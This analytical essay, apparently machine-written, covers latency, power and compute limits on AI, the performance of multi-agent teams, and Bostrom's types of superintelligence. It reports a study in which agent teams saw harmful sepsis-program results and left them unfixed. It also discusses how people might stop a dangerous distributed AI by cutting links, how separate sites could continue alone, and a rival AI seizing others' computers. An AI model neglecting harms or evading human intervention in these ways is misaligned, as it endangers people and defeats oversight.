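Most of the losses in these experiments come from poor coordination. Moving every copy into one building would remove only the losses caused by physical delay. If all 44 turns of a hybrid team in Kim and colleagues' study had waited for a round trip to the far side of the Earth, the waits would have added about 9 seconds without changing the team's answers. By comparison, writing 4,800 tokens takes nearly a minute at 84 tokens per second, the speed estimated earlier for Llama 405B on eight chips.

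Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually share internal results directly instead of writing them out. This would save time and tokens, but it wouldn't make a task like the Minecraft one easier to divide.

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how long agents waited for the slowest member of their team. With fixed assignments, the median wait was 2.6 seconds per round, about 13 times as long as a signal's round trip across the Earth. Letting agents choose their own jobs cut the wait to 1.4 seconds, but they overwrote one another's files, started jobs before the earlier ones were ready, and spent whole rounds discussing who should do what. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19, and the typical team's speed fell from 1.36 times that of a single agent to 0.88 times.

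Copies can also lose time by duplicating effort. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that teams often run slower than one agent because each worker has to rediscover information the orchestrator already has. The paper's system divides a stage of work only if this saves more time than it takes to bring workers up to date and reconcile their results. It finished tasks 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

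In *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026), a team of five agents scored 0.756 in a search for materials, while a random search with the same budget scored 0.876. Only 5% to 10% of the batches such teams loaded were distinct, although the study doesn't establish that this overlap caused the low score. So even a search, which should be easy to divide, can go badly if nobody prevents the agents from duplicating each other's work.

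Teams may also check their work less. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders. The two setups' budgets weren't matched, so the comparison doesn't test efficiency.

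With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with two weaker ones. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. More capable models therefore don't reliably close the gap.

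Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the loss in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. A group chat helped some models but not others, and peer review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. Faster messages wouldn't have helped agents that saw a problem but left it for others to fix.

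### Whether a team is a single reasoning system

A team of copies has a low latency ratio. If each copy takes 6 seconds to write a 500-token message and the signal takes 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, the ratio is about 0.02. But a low ratio shows only that the copies could act together. To count as a single reasoning system, they must also need one another's results before taking the next step.

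By that standard, the team is not a single system while each copy writes its chain of thought, because no copy needs a message from another to write its next token. The team can be a single system over a whole project, if an orchestrator has to receive every report before it assigns the next stage. The 950 agents that searched for enzymes were mostly separate systems, because they could examine most candidates without exchanging messages.

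The teams with a shared forum come closer to the functional unity that the split-brain studies tested for, because one agent's discovery can change what another does. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's improved solution within ten minutes. Ten teams of ten are still ten systems, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they do well partly because they are kept separate. Such groups resemble what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence more than one enlarged mind.

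## Whether a large but slow intelligence would still matter

The comments on *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a post from 2011 or earlier on LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and AI), include a debate about whether enlarging a mind is useful. The post's author thought that physics rules out "Jupiter brains", or planet-sized computers. The author argued that a machine's memory grows with its mass, but its efficiency falls as its radius grows because it loses more time to signal delays and has more trouble shedding heat. The author would probably choose a computer ten billion times smaller than a planet over a planet-sized one.

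A commenter replied that light gets from one side of the Earth to the other in 22 milliseconds, a minor delay for a large brain. The commenter added that reversible computing would keep the heat manageable and that people would want the extra storage. The author answered that 22 milliseconds seems short only to a mind that runs at the speed of neurons, and that light would be very slow for a mind thousands or millions of times faster.

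The figure of 22 milliseconds is too low, because light takes about that long just to reach the centre of the Earth. It takes 42 milliseconds to go straight through, and a signal in glass fibre takes 100 milliseconds to get halfway round. The correction makes little difference to either side's argument. A tenth of a second is still short for a person, while *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* estimates that a round trip across the Earth would feel like three days to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

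The author then conceded that the size argument was "more against a single big global brain" and that datacentres with huge numbers of AIs made sense. Even the author's preferred computer could be enormous. A ball with a ten-billionth of the Earth's volume would be about 6 km wide, much bigger than any existing computer.

The author also argued that humans, elephants and whales, which evolved large brains separately, all seemed to level off at 100 to 200 billion neurons, perhaps because signals would take too long to cross a larger brain. Another commenter saw no reason to think brains had stopped growing. Even if the author was right, brains are a poor guide to the size limits of machines. A signal in glass fibre travels about 40 million times faster than one in a typical long nerve fibre, so an optical network with the same 25-millisecond crossing time as a human brain could be 5,000 km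 wide.

### What the counter-view has to show

Anyone who thinks a large, slow system would still matter has to defend four claims:

1. A system's impact depends on what it achieves in a day, not in a clock cycle.
2. A system can be slow compared with a chip and still fast compared with a person.
3. Better thinking can make up for slower thinking.
4. Many valuable problems allow days or longer to think.

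The claim about daily results (1) is true for some kinds of work and false for others. Sandberg gives several reasons why people pay for faster computing. One is that a faster process produces more in the same time, which a large system can match by doing more things at once. Another is that some results must come before a particular event. An earthquake warning is useful only if it stops the trains before the shock arrives, and extra hardware doesn't help if the warning comes too late.

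Scientific discoveries fall between these cases. Sandberg describes Bostrom's theory that the value of a discovery depends only on how much sooner it makes the answer available. Suppose researchers would otherwise take ten years to find a treatment. A system that finds it in a month provides over 99% of the benefit of one that finds it in an hour. But if someone else would have found it within a week, the slower system adds nothing.

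### Three kinds of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours, and delay affects each differently. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes them.

A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's examples: a mind 10,000 times faster than a person could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Long signal paths directly limit this kind of mind.

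A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. Its members can think locally and exchange finished results, so the distance between them slows the system very little.

A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they have. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that Bostrom requires it to be at least as fast as a human mind. A large, slow mind would have to be of this kind to justify its size, so it could be slower than other machines but no slower than a human mind.

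A system as wide as the Earth could match human speed without much difficulty. According to BioNumbers, people take 140 to 160 milliseconds to react to a sound and 180 to 200 milliseconds to react to a light. A signal can travel to the far side of the Earth and back in about 200 milliseconds. Thinking takes longer than reacting, and *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?* describes a model of the mind in which one cycle of human thought takes 300 to 600 milliseconds, though cycles overlap and a new one starts about every 100 milliseconds.

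### A country of geniuses

The best-known picture of a superhuman system in a datacentre is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would consist of millions of copies of one model, each running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

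In Bostrom's terms, this is mainly a collective superintelligence with fast members. It is also close to what the LessWrong author conceded. Each copy could run within a small part of one building, so the argument against planet-sized minds doesn't apply to it.

Even a single model spread across a continent could reach Amodei's lower speed with a good drafter. If a person speaks 150 words a minute, ten times that speed is about 33 tokens per second and a hundred times is about 330. The earlier estimates for a model split by layers over 5,000 km were 20 tokens per second without a drafter and up to 67 with a good one. A copy on fast chips in one building can exceed 700 tokens per second. Words per second are only a rough measure of thought, since a model may need more or fewer words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

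### One global exchange per second

Suppose a system spans the Earth and combines results from all its parts once a second, as in the layered design described earlier. It does so about 31.5 million times a year, and its parts have time for millions of local exchanges between global exchanges.

A laboratory whose members share results every working day does so about 250 times a year. The global system would complete that many exchanges in just over four minutes, and a century's worth in about seven hours.

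This comparison leaves out the full day's work that the laboratory's members do between meetings, but the system's parts would also get a lot done in a second. At 760 tokens per second, one chain of thought produces about 570 words each second. If a researcher writes 2,000 words a day, one chain writes as much in 3.5 seconds, and each site could run many chains at once.

The system's parts could also share much more at each exchange than people can. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person would need more than 300 years to express as many bits as a link of 100 gigabits per second carries in one second. Most of the machine's bits would be raw intermediate numbers, worth far less than the same number of bits of human speech. Still, the parts would not have to reduce all their information to a short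 report.

Institutions do useful work with much slower exchanges. *Superintelligence 5* points out that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them, yet complete projects that no member could complete alone. This supports the claim that a system can be slow compared with a chip and still outpace people (2). It doesn't show that the system would be one mind, since institutions are closer to Bostrom's collective kind of intelligence.

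### How much better the thinking would have to be

The claim that quality can make up for speed (3) can be put as a simple condition. If a large system needs n₁ steps of t₁ seconds each to solve a problem, and a compact one needs n₂ steps of t₂ seconds, the large system finishes first when

n₁ × t₁ < n₂ × t₂

In an extreme case, every token of the large system's reasoning has to travel around the equator, so each takes 0.2 seconds. A compact system that writes a token every 1.31 milliseconds is about 150 times faster. If the compact system needs a million tokens, it finishes in 22 minutes, and the large one has to find the answer in about 6,500 tokens to finish in the same time.

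That would be a very large saving, and nobody knows whether a bigger model could achieve it. But if the compact system would never find the answer, the large one is better at any speed.

A recent proof suggests that a higher-quality intelligence is sometimes unnecessary. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a claim about networks that had been open for about 50 years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who called the proof short and elementary and thought people could have found it in the 1980s. Bloom suspects that human mathematicians tried the obvious approach and gave up when it failed, while the model kept trying small variations. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the model not to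 give up. Fast, compact copies of a model are well suited to this kind of persistence.

Bloom expected only a small share of open problems to be like this one, but AI has solved many more since then. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) counts dozens within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved in November with the help of internal Claude models. Either persistence solves more problems than Bloom thought or newer models reason better, but the progress did not require a planet-sized mind in either case.

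### Problems that allow days of thought

Published run times support the claim that valuable problems do not need immediate answers (4). In just under an hour, 64 subagents, copies that each handled part of the work, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, while other efforts took days.

RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* describes an Anthropic model that directed its own work for a day and a half on a million-dollar prize problem more than 150 years old. The model tried 650 ideas, used 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens. Two of the company's mathematicians checked the results, which were then put into the proof checker Lean. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). *Did AI Just Solve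 One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's work built on earlier human research and led to a dispute over credit.

The table shows how often a system with one global exchange per second could combine its results in the same time.

| Effort | Agents | Time | Global exchanges possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cycle double cover conjecture | 64 | Just under 1 hour | About 3,600 |
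| Anthropic, million-dollar problem | 60 | 1.5 days | About 130,000 |
| OpenAI, 88-hour run | 10,000 | 88 hours | About 317,000 |

The Anthropic run produced 31 million tokens at about 240 per second, which is only 4 per second for each of its 60 subagents if all of them ran throughout. A single model whose layers were spread round the equator could write up to 5 tokens per second. The subagents probably wrote in faster bursts with waits in between, so spreading each one round the Earth would still have lengthened the run. But a longer run might have been acceptable for a problem that had been open for a century and a half.

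These examples are successes that companies chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how long hard problems usually take. A long run also doesn't prove that the thinking had to happen in sequence. OpenAI fitted about a century of agent time into the 88-hour run by using many agents at once.

In laboratory science, the delay often comes from experiments rather than computation. Amodei notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years. If each round of research needs a week-long experiment, a system that thinks for an hour between experiments is less than 1% slower overall than one that thinks for a minute. The global system could complete about 600,000 exchanges during that week.

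Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one. He argues that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and that researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. If he is right, a mind's speed matters much less in biology than in mathematics.

### A compact rival

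A smaller system could reach the same result sooner, and sometimes the first to reach a result gets nearly all the value. Sandberg cites a claim that a one-millisecond advantage in financial trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. A signal travels only about 200 km through fibre in that time. Sandberg also observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another, and they might exclude a slow global mind altogether.

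A large system can avoid some of these losses because it contains compact parts. Its part in London could trade there without waiting for the part in Tokyo. The rival has a real advantage only when the large system needs results from distant parts before it can make the winning move.

How much slowness matters depends on how close the rival is. In mathematics in late 2026, when problems were being solved every week, a system that took an extra month might often have come second. A system with a lead of several years would easily stay ahead despite such a delay.

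The objection is decisive if the rival is equally capable and its first move can stop everyone else from acting, for instance by taking over their computers. The danger would then come from the compact system, and competition for speed could make it worse. Sandberg describes a model of teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which safety work slows a team down and the race tends to produce unsafe systems.

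### The same hardware as separate copies

An operator with enough chips for one enormous mind could run many smaller ones instead. The experiments on agent teams support this option, since several small teams did better than one large team with the same number of agents. Even a team may be unnecessary. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports 372 results in which an unreleased OpenAI model resolved or made substantial progress on open problems. Almost all of them came from one agent working from one prompt.

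A unified mind would have the advantage if a problem needed more knowledge in one place than any copy could hold, but that point is a long way off. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run would have enough memory for a model of up to about 10 quadrillion parameters, about 140 times the size of the planned one.

A disagreement in the comments on *Superintelligence 5* bears on whether copies would eventually run into problems. One commenter, working from four lists of major advances, estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists can't read or absorb most of their colleagues' work. Another, who had worked on graphene, blamed a shrinking supply of easy discoveries. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable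 result required extremely difficult ones.

If poor organisation is the main cause, a single mind that took in every result could do much better than many copies. If the easy discoveries have run out, that mind would face the same hard problems as everyone else. Both explanations fit the figures, which are one commenter's informal estimate.

If separate copies matched a single giant system on every kind of long problem, with the same chips and the same deadline, there would be good reason not to build the giant system. But that result would not make a datacentre full of capable copies any less worrying.

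### Events that won't wait

Some decisions have to be made before a large, slow system could complete a single global exchange. Sandberg gives the example of an airbag controller, which must decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Other emergencies leave time for many exchanges. A missile takes about 5 minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi and about 30 between Moscow and Washington. A system that completes one global exchange per second could complete about 300 during the first flight and 1,800 during the second.

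Slow systems can also prepare fast responses in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, although the company may have spent months or years working out its procedures and incentives. A global mind could likewise leave instructions with its local parts.

Prepared responses work only for events that someone foresaw. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far. Sandberg warns that these rules may miss any problem they don't describe, and so create a false sense of security.

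Speed causes errors too. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a message about a war fought 40 years earlier. Automated traders had no time to check what it meant, and once prices began to move, it no longer made sense to act on the true information alone. A slower system that waited for better evidence would have avoided the mistake but could still have lost money to faster traders.

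Slow reactions are a decisive weakness in a large mind only when an event is too fast for the whole system to handle and too unfamiliar for its local parts. People might be able to use such events against a dangerous system, but they would have to act within seconds, so they too would need fast machines and plans made in advance.

### No sign yet that size helps

The most serious weakness in the counter-view is that nobody has shown that one mind benefits from being so large. The mathematical results came from individual agents and teams, not from a single model that had to span distant sites. *Superintelligence 5* reports finding little evidence of how much more intelligent human groups become as they gain members.

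A fair test would compare one spread-out model with a set of compact copies, using the same chips, energy and time, on problems that need more information than any one copy can hold. If the large model solved problems that the copies never solved, its delay would be worth accepting. If it did no better, its long links would have brought no benefit. The claim that quality can make up for speed (3) would still be true in principle, but spreading a model over more hardware would not be a way to achieve that quality.

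Such a result would also remove the special danger of a giant unified mind, but not the danger that Amodei (2026) describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine a national security adviser facing a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. According to Fortune (2026), the essay predicts that by about 2027 computing clusters will be large enough to run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed. Amodei says that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people, but his imagined country takes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

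### How much delay would give people time to respond

Whether people can respond to a dangerous system depends on how fast it acts compared with governments and companies, which often take days or weeks to decide. Sandberg describes Bostrom's distinction between slow, medium and fast take-offs (rapid growth in the power of AI). In a slow take-off, society has time for considered action. In a medium one, people can still carry out plans they made beforehand. In a fast one, events move too quickly for human decisions to matter.

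Signal delay on Earth is far too short to turn a fast take-off into a slow one. A system that combined its results once a second would do so 86,400 times before a committee could meet the next day. A system would have to be about 26 billion km wide, nearly three times the width of Neptune's orbit, for light to take a day to cross it.

If a dangerous system's plans depended on experiments, factories or construction, waiting for these could slow it far more than the delays in its internal links would. A plan that needed only computers and the internet would involve few such waits.

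Long links between sites give people one way to intervene, which is to cut the cables. This would stop a system that was dangerous only as a whole, but if each site could carry on with the same plan alone, it would leave several dangerous systems instead of one.

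## What these limits mean for AI forecasts

A forecast that AI will soon hit a physical limit could be about the size of the largest training run, the speed of one chain of thought, the number of copies running, or what AI systems can do. Delay, heat and power affect these very differently.

Power, chips and data limit the size of a training run long before the latency wall does. The speed of one chain of thought depends on how fast chips can read memory and synchronise, so a developer can increase it without training a larger model. The number of copies of a model that can run at once depends on the total supply of chips and electricity, and latency hardly affects it. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Capability depends on all of these factors and on algorithms, so no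 physical limit caps it directly.

### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest run that year would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. The table shows how large a run each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Supply or conditions assumed for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
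|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Modern networks, larger batches | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a 27-megawatt cluster. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. One company might be able to supply about 8 gigawatts to a run spread over several American sites.

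The bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the memory itself. The supply of silicon wafers mattered less. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest known training set. Under the Chinchilla rule, 30 times the text suits a model 30 times larger, so a training run could use 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply of data.

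Epoch AI's latency range includes the limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, but it rests on different assumptions. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens and runs of nine months, which raise the limit. It also counted more delay, with eight multiplications per layer in each step, each taking 13.7 microseconds if every exchange stays inside one server. Those assumptions allow a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. But a run that large would have to split each layer across many servers, which raises the delay to about 50 microseconds per multiplication and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Letting batches grow with the model raises the limit again.

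Even the low end of the latency range is 15 times the size of the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Power would limit training first, and then chips. Distance between sites wasn't a serious obstacle either. On an 11,000 km loop of fibre, each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds, which still allows up to 240 million training steps in 300 days.

### The 2024 projection, two years later

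In a separate 2024 article, Epoch AI projected that training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where data movement starts to limit efficiency, in around three years. That looks too early even by the article's own figures. The largest known run had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit was 400 times higher, which would take 3.7 to 4.3 years to reach at growth of four to five times a year. The three-year estimate matches a chart caption in the same article that gives the gap as only about 100 times.

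Two years of growth at that rate would have brought the largest run to around 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. The largest known run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely disclose these figures, so the 2026 record is uncertain. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a run the company has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

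The limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 40 times larger than a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the old rate of growth, runs would reach it in 2029. But in October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest run grows no faster than that, it will reach the limit around the end of 2030. It will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, around 2033.

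Power is also in short supply. Colossus 2, the largest datacentre operating in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts for its computers by Epoch AI's estimate, 35 times as much as Llama's cluster. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips twice as efficient as the H100, it could do about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, so a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need nearly three such sites. Power at a single site therefore still limits a three-month run before data movement does, and long before latency does, so the 2024 ranking of these limits has held up better than the 2024 date. The data-movement limit has probably risen too, because developers such as Arcee now train with much larger batches.

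Developers also had reasons not to build the largest model they could. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 (pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text). Following the earlier pattern of GPT releases would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run needed at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, while OpenAI had about 500,000 in early 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve models.

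### Why a cap on hardware is not a cap on capability

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is under a fifth of the largest known run of 2025, and some of these models were among the most capable in the world. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Because it covers only "most" models, the largest may have used more.

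Forecasters often deal with this by estimating effective compute:

effective compute = FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose latency held every run to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but each year's methods needed only a third as much arithmetic as the previous year's for the same result. After four years, a run at the cap would match a run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP using the original methods, which is 81 times the cap. A limit on FLOP therefore limits capability only if algorithms also stop improving.

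Reinforcement learning shows how far the two can separate. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the same post's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

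| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both reasoning models.

Pretraining progress has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. In those figures, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the change may be smaller on other text. It's also impossible to tell from the trend alone how much of the change came from better methods and how much from more computing.

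More direct evidence about the cause comes from Anthropic, which gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR's researchers guessed that much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. The finding may apply only to tasks that a program or a model can grade. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's plausible range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3 times, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

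AI progress had already sped up before 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

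A shortage of hardware could still slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test new methods by training models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, calls compute an important foundation for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with much of the recent gain. But researchers can run many small experiments in parallel, and the AI systems that help them can run as separate copies. The latency limit on a single giant training run would therefore barely affect this work, though more chips and power would speed it up.

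Some government rules use training compute to decide which models to cover. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports McCandlish's warning that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. backslashN fears that treaties based on monitoring large clusters would miss dangerous projects. Nesov answers that whether they would depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

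### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further effective compute could grow, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

For software, they compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and they expected training GPT-6 to take 10²⁹, five orders of magnitude more. They then add 4 to 12 orders because people spend little of their lives studying, better data could speed up learning, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

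For chip technology, they add about two orders of magnitude for conventional designs, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 200-fold improvement. Approaching the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, would bring the total to about six orders of magnitude. This assumes that each operation erases ten bits, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today.

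For chip production, they suppose that AI's share of electricity could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these would increase production by about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add nine more. With the gains from software and chip technology included, the total is 24 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, or 33 using the Sun's entire output.

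Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note, and several steps are weak. The software figure is the largest and the least certain. It depends on counting an operation in a model as equal to one in a brain, and most of it comes from the judgement that software can improve by 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. The GPT-6 figure of 10²⁹ FLOP also turned out far too high. OpenAI has since released models under that name, and Colossus 2 would need about three and a half years to do that much computation at the efficiency assumed above. The gap between a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the computation in a human lifetime is 2.7 orders of magnitude, and using that gap lowers the software midpoint from 13 to about 11.

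The chip figure depends on circuits unlike any in use. Ho and colleagues' estimates for transistor switches imply that even a 4-bit operation needs 30 to 30,000 times as much energy as Davidson and colleagues assume, not counting the energy used by the wires. Achieving the production figure would require capturing roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Total effective compute also doesn't show how much of it one system could use. If chip technology added six orders of magnitude and production added five, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would grow to 5 × 10³⁷. That is more than ten times the highest latency wall that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, 3 × 10³⁶. Unless training methods changed, developers would have to use much of that hardware for separate training runs, reinforcement learning or running more copies of a model.

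### The case that hardware will stop AI soon

Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks much less room remains. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that forecasters treat computing as abstract and forget that it is physical. He stresses that moving data takes more resources relative to arithmetic as transistors shrink.

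His argument about timing starts from the claim that each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources. When GPUs were also improving exponentially, developers could pay for this with roughly linear spending. He says that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features manufacturers can add only once, such as faster memory and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit arithmetic. He expected rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027 and thought scaling had one or two years left. He also considers the transformer, the design behind current language models, close to physically optimal, so he doubts that even a superintelligence could improve it much.

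Dan Fu of Together AI replied to Dettmers a week later. According to the summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running models often uses less than 10%. Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware, because developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips. The two debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data between memory and processor.

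The gains in Fu's reply would delay the limit but not remove it. Raising utilisation from 20% can bring at most a fivefold gain, and developers can make that gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. Capacity that sits idle while models run is harder to use for faster thinking, because filling it with other people's requests doesn't speed up a single chain of thought.

Even if Dettmers is right about chips, training would be less constrained than his title suggests. Without the fourfold gain in chip efficiency that Epoch AI expected, the 2030 training run it projected would need about 22 gigawatts instead of 6. A single site is unlikely to supply that much power, but it is within the range Epoch AI considered possible across several sites. The cost would rise steeply, and developers might decide not to pay it.

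His conclusion about capability has held up less well. He expected incremental improvements, but the following year METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace, without growth in training compute to explain it. He did warn that software could overtake scaling and make expensive hardware a liability, which fits Anthropic's low FLOP figures better than his claim that little remains to improve. His definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also includes physical work. He thinks robots will have limited economic effects because data about the physical world costs so much to collect, and progress in mathematics and programming doesn't settle whether he is right about that.

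### The constraints compared

The power row uses the Colossus 2 estimate above, and the other training limits come from Epoch AI's two studies. The speed limits follow from Davies and colleagues' formula and from signal delay in fibre.

| Constraint | What it bounds | Present level | Level at which it binds | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | Size of a training run; copies at that site | About 946 megawatts at the largest datacentre | About 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months | Efficient chips, new power plants, training across sites |
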